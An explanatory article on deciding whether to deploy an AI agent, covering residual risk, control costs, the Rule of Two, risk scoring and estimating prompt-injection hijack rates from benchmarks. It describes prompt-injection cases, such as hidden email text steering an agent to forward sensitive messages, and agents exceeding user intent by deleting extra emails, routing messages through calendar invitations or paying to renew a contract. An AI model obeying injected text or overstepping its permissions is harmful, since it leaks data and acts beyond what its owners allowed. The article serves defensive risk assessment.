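# Deciding whether to deploy an AI agent: residual risk, the cost of security controls, and risk acceptance

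## The decision to deploy an agent and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or a command line. An organisation that lets an agent act on its systems takes on a risk of loss that security measures can reduce but not remove. Before deployment, someone has to judge how much risk remains with the measures in place, what the measures cost, and whether the agent's value justifies accepting the remaining risk. Most of the vocabulary for this judgement comes from enterprise risk management, the practice by which companies and public bodies handle their financial, legal, operational and security risks together.

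### What an agent is

The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses a stricter definition that requires an agent to run in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with a tool, the result goes back to the model, and the model plans again. A program that sends an email to a language model and gets back a summary has no such loop, so it is not an agent under this definition.

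The loop matters to a deployment decision because nobody writes the agent's sequence of actions in advance. The tools determine what those actions can affect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) adds that organisations can run agents with little or no human oversight.

The calculations from here on use an invented company with invented figures. The company receives 500,000 customer emails a year. Its support agent reads each one, looks up the customer's record and sends a reply. After model fees (the price of running the language model), the agent saves the company 2 million dollars a year, or 4 dollars an email. At this volume, a mistake that happens once in a million emails would occur about once every two years. Agents commonly do this kind of work. Reid and colleagues,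 who consulted Australian and other firms, describe customer-query agents in use in mid-2026, mostly under tight restrictions.

### Two ways an agent causes loss

Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads lead it to serve the attacker instead of its user. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender whose hidden text directs an email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them. That attack works only because the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send messages out. The Forum reports a proposal to forbid any agent from combining these three abilities while defences remain immature. The support agent uses all three in its ordinary work, so the rule, applied strictly, would prohibit it as designed.

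An agent can also cause loss without an attacker, by making an error or going beyond what its user intended. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gave several examples in its reply to NIST's request. A user who tells an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person might mean only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent might delete every message that meets either. An agent without access to email might pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system might work out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it was allowed to read. The support agent's failures would be more ordinary, such as a reply that contains the record of a different customer with the same name.

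A company can easily overlook losses that no attacker caused. Anthropic points out that the standard US government definition of a security incident is based on events "without lawful authority" that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An agent that does harm using permissions its owner granted does not fit that definition well, so a company that logs only break-ins would understate the losses its agent causes. NIST's notice does include this kind of harm, listing harmful behaviour by uncompromised models separately from attacks.

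Some schemes have more categories. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats misuse by the agent's own user, whether malicious or careless, as a separate risk. That category is important for a coding assistant that takes instructions from employees. The support agent takes its input from customers, and a customer who tries to misuse it is effectively an attacker.

### Why ordinary software assessment falls short

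OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent process an invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order, notices anything odd and decides whether to ask someone. The software applies fixed rules and stops when the invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. If a document-signing subscription needed for invoice processing is about to lapse, the employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager, while the software stops. The agent may infer that renewal would help with its task and try to pay, even though renewing means signing a contract. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes every individual check.

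As this example shows, an assessor can list an agent's tools and permissions but not the ways the agent will combine them. This makes an agent harder to assess than conventional software, where the assessor can list the paths through the program and ask what could go wrong on each.

What an agent reads can also change what it does. Instructions and outside content both reach the language model as text, and according to Anthropic, an agent cannot reliably tell a tool's legitimate output from instructions that someone has planted in it. Anyone with an email address can therefore send the support agent text that might steer it.

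Developers also replace the model itself every few months. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports in *Zero risk isn't the job* that one of the company's internal agents took a kind of action it had never taken before after a model upgrade, with its tools, permissions and prompts unchanged. An assessment therefore covers an agent running a particular model, and it can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent's configuration.

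Established security practice is still useful for agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents to NIST that agents bring new threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. This agreement is a matter of opinion, much of it presumably from interested parties, and measurement is currently weaker than the agreement on principles. Anthropic argues that organisations in regulated sectors cannot make informed decisions to accept risk until there are standard ways to test their own uses of agents against threats such as prompt injection. Anthropic would gain customers from such tests, but its argument seems fair. Any figure for how often an agent fails is very uncertain, and the decision to deploy has to allow for that.

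### Inherent risk, residual risk, appetite and tolerance

A control is any measure that makes a harmful event rarer or less damaging, such as a filter on incoming mail, a limit on which records the agent can open, or a person who approves replies. Inherent risk is the risk of a deployment without controls. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to the subject, defines it as risk in the absence of direct or focused action by management to alter its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the chosen controls in place.

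That wording is ambiguous for agents. Developers train their models to resist prompt injection, but the deploying organisation did not take that action and usually cannot undo it. The sensible reading is that the model's built-in resistance is part of the inherent risk, and that "control" means what the deploying organisation adds or chooses. Whichever reading an organisation prefers, it has to use it consistently, or it will count the same protection twice.

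The decision depends on residual risk, which is rarely zero even after a strong control. OpenAI describes an agent much like the support agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each message before it goes out limits what the agent can send. However, the agent may already have read a sensitive record, and it could still disclose the contents through another permitted path.

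Risk appetite is the kind and amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Senior leaders set it, often in general terms. Risk tolerance is a measurable limit derived from that appetite. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion to NIST's general guide, illustrates both with imaginary organisations. A retailer's leaders want as little disruption as possible on websites that customers use, so the tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5 per cent of customers. A university expects students to lose some laptops but has no appetite for losing sensitive data, so it tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10 per cent of the laptops, provided it prohibits storing sensitive data on them.

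The university's example is more instructive for agents because the university tolerates a frequent small loss only after preventing the rare serious one. For the support agent, a tolerance might be a maximum yearly chance of losing more than a given sum.

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by a person with the authority to make it, to proceed with a known residual risk. An engineer does not accept the risk on the company's behalf by switching an agent on, and a manager who has never seen an estimate of the risk cannot accept it knowingly. Clinton likewise describes acceptance as a deliberate act by humans who have the authority for it. The agent cannot accept the risk itself, and the organisation that deployed it is accountable for the outcome.

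### The four treatments of a risk

An organisation can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. NIST's guides use these four headings, with "mitigate" for "reduce".

Avoiding a risk means making sure the event cannot happen, by dropping the activity or redesigning it. The company could leave its email to human staff, or it could keep the agent but remove its ability to send, which avoids harm from automatic replies but leaves other risks in place. Quinn and colleagues recommend avoidance when no cost-effective method reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and they add that the organisation should count the cost of the opportunity it gives up. For the support agent, that cost is up to 2 million dollars a year.

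Reducing a risk means applying controls that make the event less likely or less damaging. Controls can also create risks, such as lower productivity when staff find a security step hard to use. Transferring a risk means shifting some of its consequences to another party, typically an insurer. Some consequences can't be transferred by any contract, and Quinn and colleagues give the loss of customers' trust as an example. Accepting a risk means carrying it and continuing to monitor it, perhaps with money set aside in case it occurs.

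In practice an organisation combines these treatments. It might remove the agent's access to payment details, filter incoming mail, insure against a large data breach and accept the remaining risk. It should not confuse neglecting a risk with avoiding it, because a risk that nobody has examined is untreated and the organisation still bears it.

### The decision as one comparison

The decision comes down to a sum that the organisation works out for each set of controls it might use:

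**net value = benefit of the agent − cost of the controls − expected residual loss − charge for rare large losses**

All four amounts are per year. The organisation takes the set of controls with the highest net value and compares that value with the net value of the best alternative to the agent. The agent passes if its net value is higher.

The parts of this sum are familiar. Quinn and colleagues advise the owner of a risk to consider avoiding it altogether when responding to it would cost more than the activity is worth. Reid and colleagues leave the deploying organisation to weigh its exposure against the cost of controls, and to decide whether those controls manage the risk well enough to deploy at all. When the parts are combined in one sum, anyone arguing for a control has to include its cost, and anyone arguing for an agent has to include the losses it could cause.

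The benefit depends on the controls, which is why the sum is worked out for whole sets of controls. If a person had to approve every reply, the support agent would save much less than 2 million dollars, and that shortfall is a real cost, just like a software licence. Anthropic says that requiring approval for every action removes much of the efficiency an agent is meant to bring. The shortfall must be counted once, either as a lower benefit or as a cost of the control.

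Expected residual loss is the number of incidents the organisation expects in a year with the controls in place, multiplied by the average cost of an incident. A control that costs 1 dollar an email would cost 500,000 dollars a year, a quarter of the support agent's saving. It is worth adding only if it reduces the sum of the expected residual loss and the charge for large losses by more than that amount.

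The decision includes a charge for rare large losses because an average hides the difference between steady small losses and a remote chance of disaster. In Quinn and colleagues' formula, exposure is the loss multiplied by its probability, so a certain loss of $10,000 a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $10 million come out the same. Few companies would be indifferent between them, since the larger loss might force a company to borrow on bad terms or cut other work. The charge puts a yearly price on that difference. A very large company that could absorb the loss might set the charge close to zero.

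The company needs to assess the best alternative as carefully as the agent, because an agent that improves on the present arrangement can still be worse than another option. The 2 million dollars is a saving over the company's present way of answering its mail, so carrying on as before scores zero, or somewhat less if staff also occasionally send records to the wrong people. Other options are ordinary software that answers the simplest questions from templates, an agent that only drafts replies, or a delay of some months until better models and controls arrive.

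Refusing to deploy an agent may also carry risk. Clinton warns that when security teams say no, employees connect agents on their own, and the company has no record of what those agents do and generally no way to switch them off. Anthropic also argues that companies give up more by not deploying agents as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. Both arguments come from a company that sells agents. They are a reason to estimate the loss from refusing, but not to assume it is large. For the support agent, the risk of unapproved use looks modest, because an employee could hardly connect the company's whole customer mailbox to an agent unnoticed.

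A deployment with positive net value may still be forbidden, because an organisation can set a separate limit on large losses. Quinn and colleagues give the example of an enterprise whose risk executives rule out any risk that rates high on both likelihood and impact where the costs exceed 500,000 dollars. The charge only makes a dangerous deployment less attractive, so a limit that rules it out is the right treatment for a loss that the organisation could not survive or has no right to impose on its customers. Developers face the same kind of constraint. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview had too large a blast radius, meaning the extent and severity of the harm it could cause, to ship in April 2026.

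## Sizing what an agent could do

Before estimating how often an agent will fail, an assessor can establish what it reads, what it can change and how far harm could spread. Most of this is visible in the agent's design and permission settings. These findings are enough to decide some cases and often reveal a dangerous permission that the agent never needed, though they don't give the probability of harm or its financial cost.

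### Four questions about access

In July 2026, Clinton set out the four questions Anthropic's security team asks about every proposed agent. The team first asks what untrusted content the agent reads, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email, web pages or public code. It then asks what actions the agent can take and on whose behalf, since an agent that only reads raises different concerns from one that also writes, and every action happens under somebody's account.

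The third question is about the blast radius, which Clinton measures as scope times severity. Scope runs from a single file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly or an annoyance to a data exposure or a full incident. Finally, the team asks what it can observe. It checks whether the logs separate the agent's actions from a user's, and whether they reach the system security staff already use to investigate incidents.

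An agent that reads nothing untrusted has little risk of being hijacked by outsiders, but it can still make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong internal files. Clinton advises moving quickly with such agents because the risk specific to agents is near zero, which underestimates the risk of mistakes. Anthropic's team judged that its own incident-response agent read no untrusted content, yet this was the agent that acted in a new way after a model upgrade.

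The support agent does badly on the first question because strangers write all 500,000 emails it reads each year. The customer records may also be untrusted if customers can fill in fields such as a delivery note. As for actions, the agent opens records and sends replies to outsiders in the company's name.

The description so far doesn't say which customer records the agent can open, and its blast radius depends on that. If its account can open any customer's record, the scope is the entire customer database and the severity is a data exposure. If software outside the model opens only the verified sender's record, a hijacked agent can reach one customer's data at a time. The agent also needs its own account for observability, because if it works through an employee's mailbox account, nobody can tell its replies from the employee's in the logs.

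Clinton asks these questions to find the conditions for approval, and the guiding principle is to grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task. For the support agent, the conditions would include a separate account, access to the sender's record only, replies only to the address on that record, and a log of every lookup and message. None of these requires estimating how often attacks succeed, and none should make the agent much less useful.

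### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI divides blast radius into three measures. The reachable surface is everything open to the agent, which includes the systems and data it can get into, what it can do there and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible once security controls are enforced. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

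Only enforced limits shrink the effective blast radius. A database permission that refuses requests for another customer's data is one example. Instructing the agent never to reveal that data may improve its behaviour, but it doesn't shrink the effective blast radius, because a hijacked or mistaken agent may ignore the instruction. OpenAI recommends placing enforced limits as close as possible to the effect, for example by having the payment system itself enforce a payment threshold.

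In OpenAI's customer-case example, approving each message cannot undo a sensitive read, because approval limits the completed effect of sending but does not reduce the reachable surface. The company deploying the agent therefore has to limit what it reads as well as what it sends. OpenAI also wants teams to review tools in combination, since access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages are each fairly harmless alone but together give the agent a way to disclose that data.

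The most an agent could do also depends on how long it runs before someone checks it. The support agent handles about 1,370 emails a day. If nobody approves replies and the only independent check is a daily look at the logs, a fault could affect a whole day's replies before anyone decides whether to stop it. An automatic halt after an unusual number of record lookups would reduce the number of affected replies without slowing ordinary work.

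### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same concerns into a pass-or-fail test. It considers three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session (one continuous stretch of work on the same accumulated text). An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

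This is a less strict version of the proposal to forbid the combination altogether, but it covers more cases because property C includes any change of state, such as deleting a file, as well as sending data out.

Since the support agent has all three properties, the company would have to remove or restrict one of them. Meta sets out three remedies for a similar invented case, an assistant that manages a personal inbox, and they suit a support mailbox unequally:

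- **Removing A** would mean accepting email only from trusted senders, which defeats the purpose of customer support.
- **Removing B** would leave an agent that can explain the returns policy but can't say where a customer's parcel is.
- **Restricting C** would mean that a person checks each draft, or that the agent writes only to trusted recipients. The first option requires up to 500,000 approvals a year.

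The company could also divide the work between two agents. One without access to records could answer general questions on its own, and one with access could draft replies to account queries for staff to approve. Or the company could rely on the clause about other reliable validation and have ordinary software check that each reply goes to the account holder and contains only that person's data. The company would have to test whether such a check is reliable enough, and the rule gives no standard for it.

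An agent can pass the test and still be unsafe. Simon Willison, the developer whose "lethal trifecta" of agent abilities inspired Meta's rule, objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent able to read untrusted input and change state may do harm even without private data. A support agent with no access to records could still promise refunds that the company never authorised. Meta says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or the less serious results of prompt injection, so it does not cover a reply that mistakenly includes the record of someone else with the same name.

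Supervision can also fail. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning, and the Frontier Model Forum is concerned that approvals people click through create only an illusion of oversight. An employee who has approved a thousand good drafts is unlikely to read the next one closely. The rule is most useful for flagging agents with all three properties, which need a closer look before anyone lets them run unattended.

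### A register of risks

Four questions and three properties are easy to remember, but they can miss things. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a more thorough method, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers organisations to this method for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

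An assessor begins with three sources of risk. The components of a single agent are its model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how agents connect, what access each has and how the organisation monitors them. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments. Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyse capabilities rather than individual tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things.

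The support agent can send messages that formally represent the organisation without human oversight, a capability the framework calls official communication. If staff approve every reply, the agent no longer has this capability.

A central register lists the known risks of each capability. The team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, drops those below a chosen threshold, and applies the listed controls to the rest. A hypothetical research agent starts with 38 applicable risks. Its company sets the threshold at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. A hypothetical coding agent starts with 48 risks, and 25 remain, partly because its company sets a lower likelihood threshold of 3.

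GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* describes three levels of controls: fundamental requirements that nobody may waive, standard controls that teams should adopt or adapt, and good practice for high-risk systems. The register can also include risks with no known effective control, so that a team has to decide openly whether to accept them.

This approach catches more risks than a short list of questions does, and a central team can run it across dozens of projects. Its weak point is that a risk must reach the threshold on both scales. The research agent's company would drop a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. The first step could therefore remove a rare catastrophe, even though it may be the largest part of the total risk. A company that uses such thresholds should keep every risk with a catastrophic impact, whatever its likelihood rating.

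The likelihood ratings are also less certain than they look. Khoo and colleagues give prompt injection through malicious websites a 5 because researchers have demonstrated it and an attacker needs no access to the system. Those facts suggest that the attack is easy, but not how many times a year it will happen. The loss of database tables in the coding example gets a 4, but another assessor could reasonably have chosen 2, since the accompanying note describes such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

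### A severity score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, goes further with AIVSS, a scoring system that produces a single number. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March, and the security vendor Spektion still listed that version as current in mid-2026.

The calculation starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 rating of how severe a software flaw is. An assessor then rates ten characteristics of the agent, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and how hard its decisions are to trace. Each characteristic gets 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. OWASP combines these ratings as follows:

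**score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor**

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS rating of only 2.1, but the ratings for the assistant's characteristics total 6.5. Those characteristics therefore add 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which brings the score to 7.1, a level OWASP classes as high. OWASP sensibly concludes from cases like this that the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, access or memory, because repairing the original flaw would change little.

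OWASP warns against averaging scores across findings or ranking them by decimals within a severity band, because the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. The warning is sound, but it also applies to the formula, which averages ten ratings and so gives every characteristic equal weight. Removing full autonomy and replacing untraceable decisions with complete logs each lower the sum of the ratings by one point, although removing full autonomy can prevent a loss and logs mostly help to explain one afterwards.

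The results also cluster near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples start with CVSS ratings from 2.1 to 9.4, but seven end up critical and three high. If differences within a band don't count, the system sorts ten very different problems into only two groups.

The scoring system also rates controls coarsely. If the assessor judges them strong, it multiplies the flaw's score by 0.67, so even a flaw with the maximum score of 10 drops to 6.7, or medium. A filter that stops nine attacks in ten and one that stops 999 in 1,000 might both count as strong, yet the first lets through a hundred times as many attacks. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional. Its designers chose it by consensus and intend to adjust it as evidence arrives.

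### How multiplied ratings misrank risks

Many organisations score risks more simply, by multiplying a likelihood rating by an impact rating, and often show the scores on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much, so multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order.

The following example uses invented risks unrelated to the support agent. A likelihood of 4 means one to ten incidents a year, and a 1 means fewer than one incident a century. An impact of 2 means a cost of $1,000 to $10,000, and a 5 means more than $1 million. Each step up either scale is roughly a tenfold increase.

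| Risk | Frequency | Cost per incident | Likelihood × impact | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small error | 4 a year | $2,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $8,000 |
| Larger error | 9 a year | $9,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $81,000 |
| Major breach | once in 200 years | $10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | $50,000 |

The two errors get the same score, although one costs ten times as much as the other. The major breach scores lowest, yet it costs over six times as much on average as the small error. Since each step stands for a tenfold increase, adding the ratings would make more sense than multiplying them. Adding gives all three risks a 6, which removes the false ranking but leaves the risks unranked.

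Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these problems are general. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. When frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than chance. For example, a company choosing between the small error and the major breach by score would pick the wrong one every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Agents probably have many such risks, with minor mistakes every week and a large breach once in many years.

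Careless design adds to the problems with risk matrices. An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that most of the papers examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices were not always easier to understand than text. Labels that reflected the unequal steps on the scales did help.

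Julian Talbot (2018) concedes many of the limitations of matrices but argues that they produce timely results in a workshop, make priorities somewhat more consistent and direct attention to the highest risks. Talbot adds that the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating. The point about speed is convincing, particularly where the realistic alternative is one manager's hunch.

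Consistency is more doubtful, because Cox found that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Written definitions for each rating, such as OWASP's, should reduce disagreement, but assessors who agree on the inputs can still rank risks wrongly because of the arithmetic. An article from the publisher Wolters Kluwer suggests mapping accident scenarios and checking the critical controls instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

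### What triage can settle

Triage works well at the extremes. An agent that reads only trusted material, can't change anything important and leaves complete logs can go ahead without a financial model. An agent that can open every customer record when it needs only one should go back to its designers, because the repair is cheap and no plausible estimate would justify the extra access. For agents in between, a rough rating of high, medium or low is enough to decide which proposals get the most testing and which need a senior manager's attention. OWASP recommends using its scores this way.

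The support agent is one of the cases in between. Even with a separate account and access to one record at a time, it has all three of Meta's properties. Triage shows that unsupervised use needs justification, but it can't show whether paying people to check every reply would cost more than the incidents they prevent. It also can't show whether a better filter is worth its price, because a score of 7.1 can't be subtracted from a $2 million benefit.

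Those decisions need frequencies and costs. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for using numerical ranges and probability distributions throughout, so that the uncertainty stays visible. Even a rough range is more useful than a rating. If the company believes that an incident will happen between once a year and once in ten years, and will cost $100,000 each time, the average yearly loss is between $10,000 and $100,000. A control that costs $200,000 a year and prevents only that incident would cost more than it saves, even at the highest frequency in the range.

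## Estimating how often an agent will be hijacked or go wrong

A yearly incident rate combines two things: how many chances to fail the agent meets in a year, and how often such a chance turns into a failure. For hijacking, the calculation is:

**hijacks per year = inputs per year × share that are hostile × chance that a hostile input succeeds**

In the invented example, the support agent reads 500,000 emails a year. Suppose 1 in 10,000 contains a prompt injection, which makes 50 a year, and 2 per cent of those succeed. The company should then expect one hijack a year.

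That figure is an average. If hijacks happen independently, the company has about a 37 per cent chance of a year with none and a 26 per cent chance of a year with two or more. A first year with no hijacks would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark of 28 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers. Attackers succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time when given one attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time when given 15.

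The company has to use the rate that matches what it counts. It counts hostile emails, and each email is one attempt, so the rate for Opus 5 is 0.2 per cent, which would give one hijack in ten years. The 2.0 per cent rate would be right if the company had counted 50 attackers who each sent 15 emails. Using the wrong rate changes the estimate by a factor of ten. The 2 per cent in the example is a rate per email, so it is ten times Opus 5's rate, which allows for a weaker model or for attacks better suited to this agent than the benchmark's are.

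If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5, with a *p* of 0.2 per cent and 15 attempts, this formula gives 3.0 per cent, which overstates the measured rate by half.

The formula's error can be much larger than that. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent with 200. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be almost 100 per cent. The table below makes the same comparison for several tests. The Claude models were tested without added safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in its public version, which may include some.

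| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 8.5% (11 of 129 scenarios) | 31% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67% |
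| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 66% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% |

The measured chance is lower every time because scenarios differ in difficulty. In the clearest case, the computer-use test of Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5 per cent. Repeated attempts soon succeed against a weak scenario but keep failing against a strong one. Something similar probably happened with Opus 4.6, since 78.6 per cent is 11 of 14 scenarios, which would mean that the other three withstood all 200 attempts.

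When an attacker gets more than one attempt, each further increase in the per-attempt success rate *p* adds less to the chance of at least one success. The overall chance is therefore always lower when *p* varies across scenarios than when every scenario has the same average *p*.

This is less reassuring for a company than it sounds, because its agent is a single deployment and may resemble one scenario more than the average of 14. If the support agent were like the weak scenario, 50 hostile emails a year at 7.5 per cent would produce nearly four hijacks, but if it were like the others, there might be none. The average rate of 0.54 per cent predicts about one hijack every four years, which would be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

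Attempts also affect one another. An attacker who learns from failures does better on later attempts, and one who finds an email that works can send it again. Hijacks are therefore likely to come in clusters, with several in a week after a long period with none.

A buyer should ask a developer how often attacks succeed on one attempt and after many, and in how many scenarios any attack succeeded. Not every developer publishes all of these figures. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026 found that Anthropic gave success rates at several numbers of attempts for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks. The choice of model can matter more than the number of attempts. One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

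### How much a perfect score proves

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios, and no attack succeeded when the company's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The true rate of successful attacks could still be above zero.

When all *n* independent trials fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true success rate of about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 per cent confidence, provided *n* is large. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that every trial fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For 129 trials, the limit is about 2.3 per cent.

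If an agent received fifty hostile emails a year and 2.3 per cent of them succeeded, it would be hijacked slightly more than once a year on average. Testing an agent in 129 independent trials without a hijack therefore can't rule out the rate in the example. To rule out a hijack rate above 0.2 per cent, a tester would need about 1,500 independent trials without a hijack.

Dividing 3 by the 129 scenarios gives a limit of 2.3 per cent. Anthropic made ten attempts at each scenario, or 1,290 in all, and dividing by 1,290 would lower the limit to 0.23 per cent. Using 129 is safer, because the computer-use results suggest that ten attempts at one scenario are less informative than single attempts at ten different ones. Strictly, 2.3 per cent is a limit on the success of an attacker with ten attempts, so the limit for a single attempt can be no higher and may well be lower. If several of the scenarios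 are variations on one situation, however, there are fewer than 129 independent trials and the limit rises.

### Why test scenarios are not a sample of real traffic

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the traffic the agent will meet, as a random sample would, but testers select their trials. For the Gray Swan benchmark, they started with entries to an attack competition and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use, and the attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm. For its web-browsing test, Anthropic selected environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack.

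Testers also drop tests that have become too easy. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means a published rate partly reflects how hard the testers chose to make the test.

The same model can do well on one test and badly on another. Without added safeguards, 0.45 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in coding and 29.7 per cent in web browsing. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in web browsing but worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, although the model did badly in computer use. None of these tests covers a customer-support mailbox, so a company that uses one of these figures as its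 own estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

The published rates may be too high for ordinary email. Anthropic says it deliberately gives the attacker in its tests an advantage by letting it refine attacks against the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

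The argument is weaker for the support agent, because anyone can write to it again from a new address, and its automatic replies give the sender some idea of how it reacted. Repeated attempts are detected only if someone is looking for them. Some published rates may also be too low because, as Anthropic itself warns, a model can resist a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

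Test results also go out of date quickly. Without extended reasoning, 17.4 per cent of attempts in the coding test succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.4 per cent against Opus 5, released about two months later. In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. Two more models followed on 9 November, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. A company that plans to use Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needs results for that model, and should not assume that Opus 5's 0.2 per cent applies to it.

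A company can get a better estimate by testing its own agent. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) observes that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The soundest evaluation for this purpose would use the company's own instructions and tools, a database of made-up customers, and attacks that specialists have written for customer email. If 150 distinct attacks all failed, the rule of three would support a success rate below 2 per cent, at least for attacks of that kind. Most companies could afford a test of that size.

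### How many hostile inputs arrive

The calculation also needs an estimate of how often real attackers target agents. These tests can't provide one, because the testers supply the attacks themselves. Evidence on how often attackers try is much thinner than evidence on how often they would succeed, and demonstrations are easier to find than counts of real attacks. For example, VentureBeat describes how researchers at the security firm PromptArmor extracted confidential files through Anthropic's Claude Cowork days after its launch. This showed that the attack was possible, but not how many criminals are trying it.

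Counting known victims would underestimate how often agents are hijacked. An agent can carry out an attacker's instructions and still return a normal-looking answer, so a victim may never find out. Counting the attacks that a filter catches also gives too low a number, because it leaves out the attacks the filter missed.

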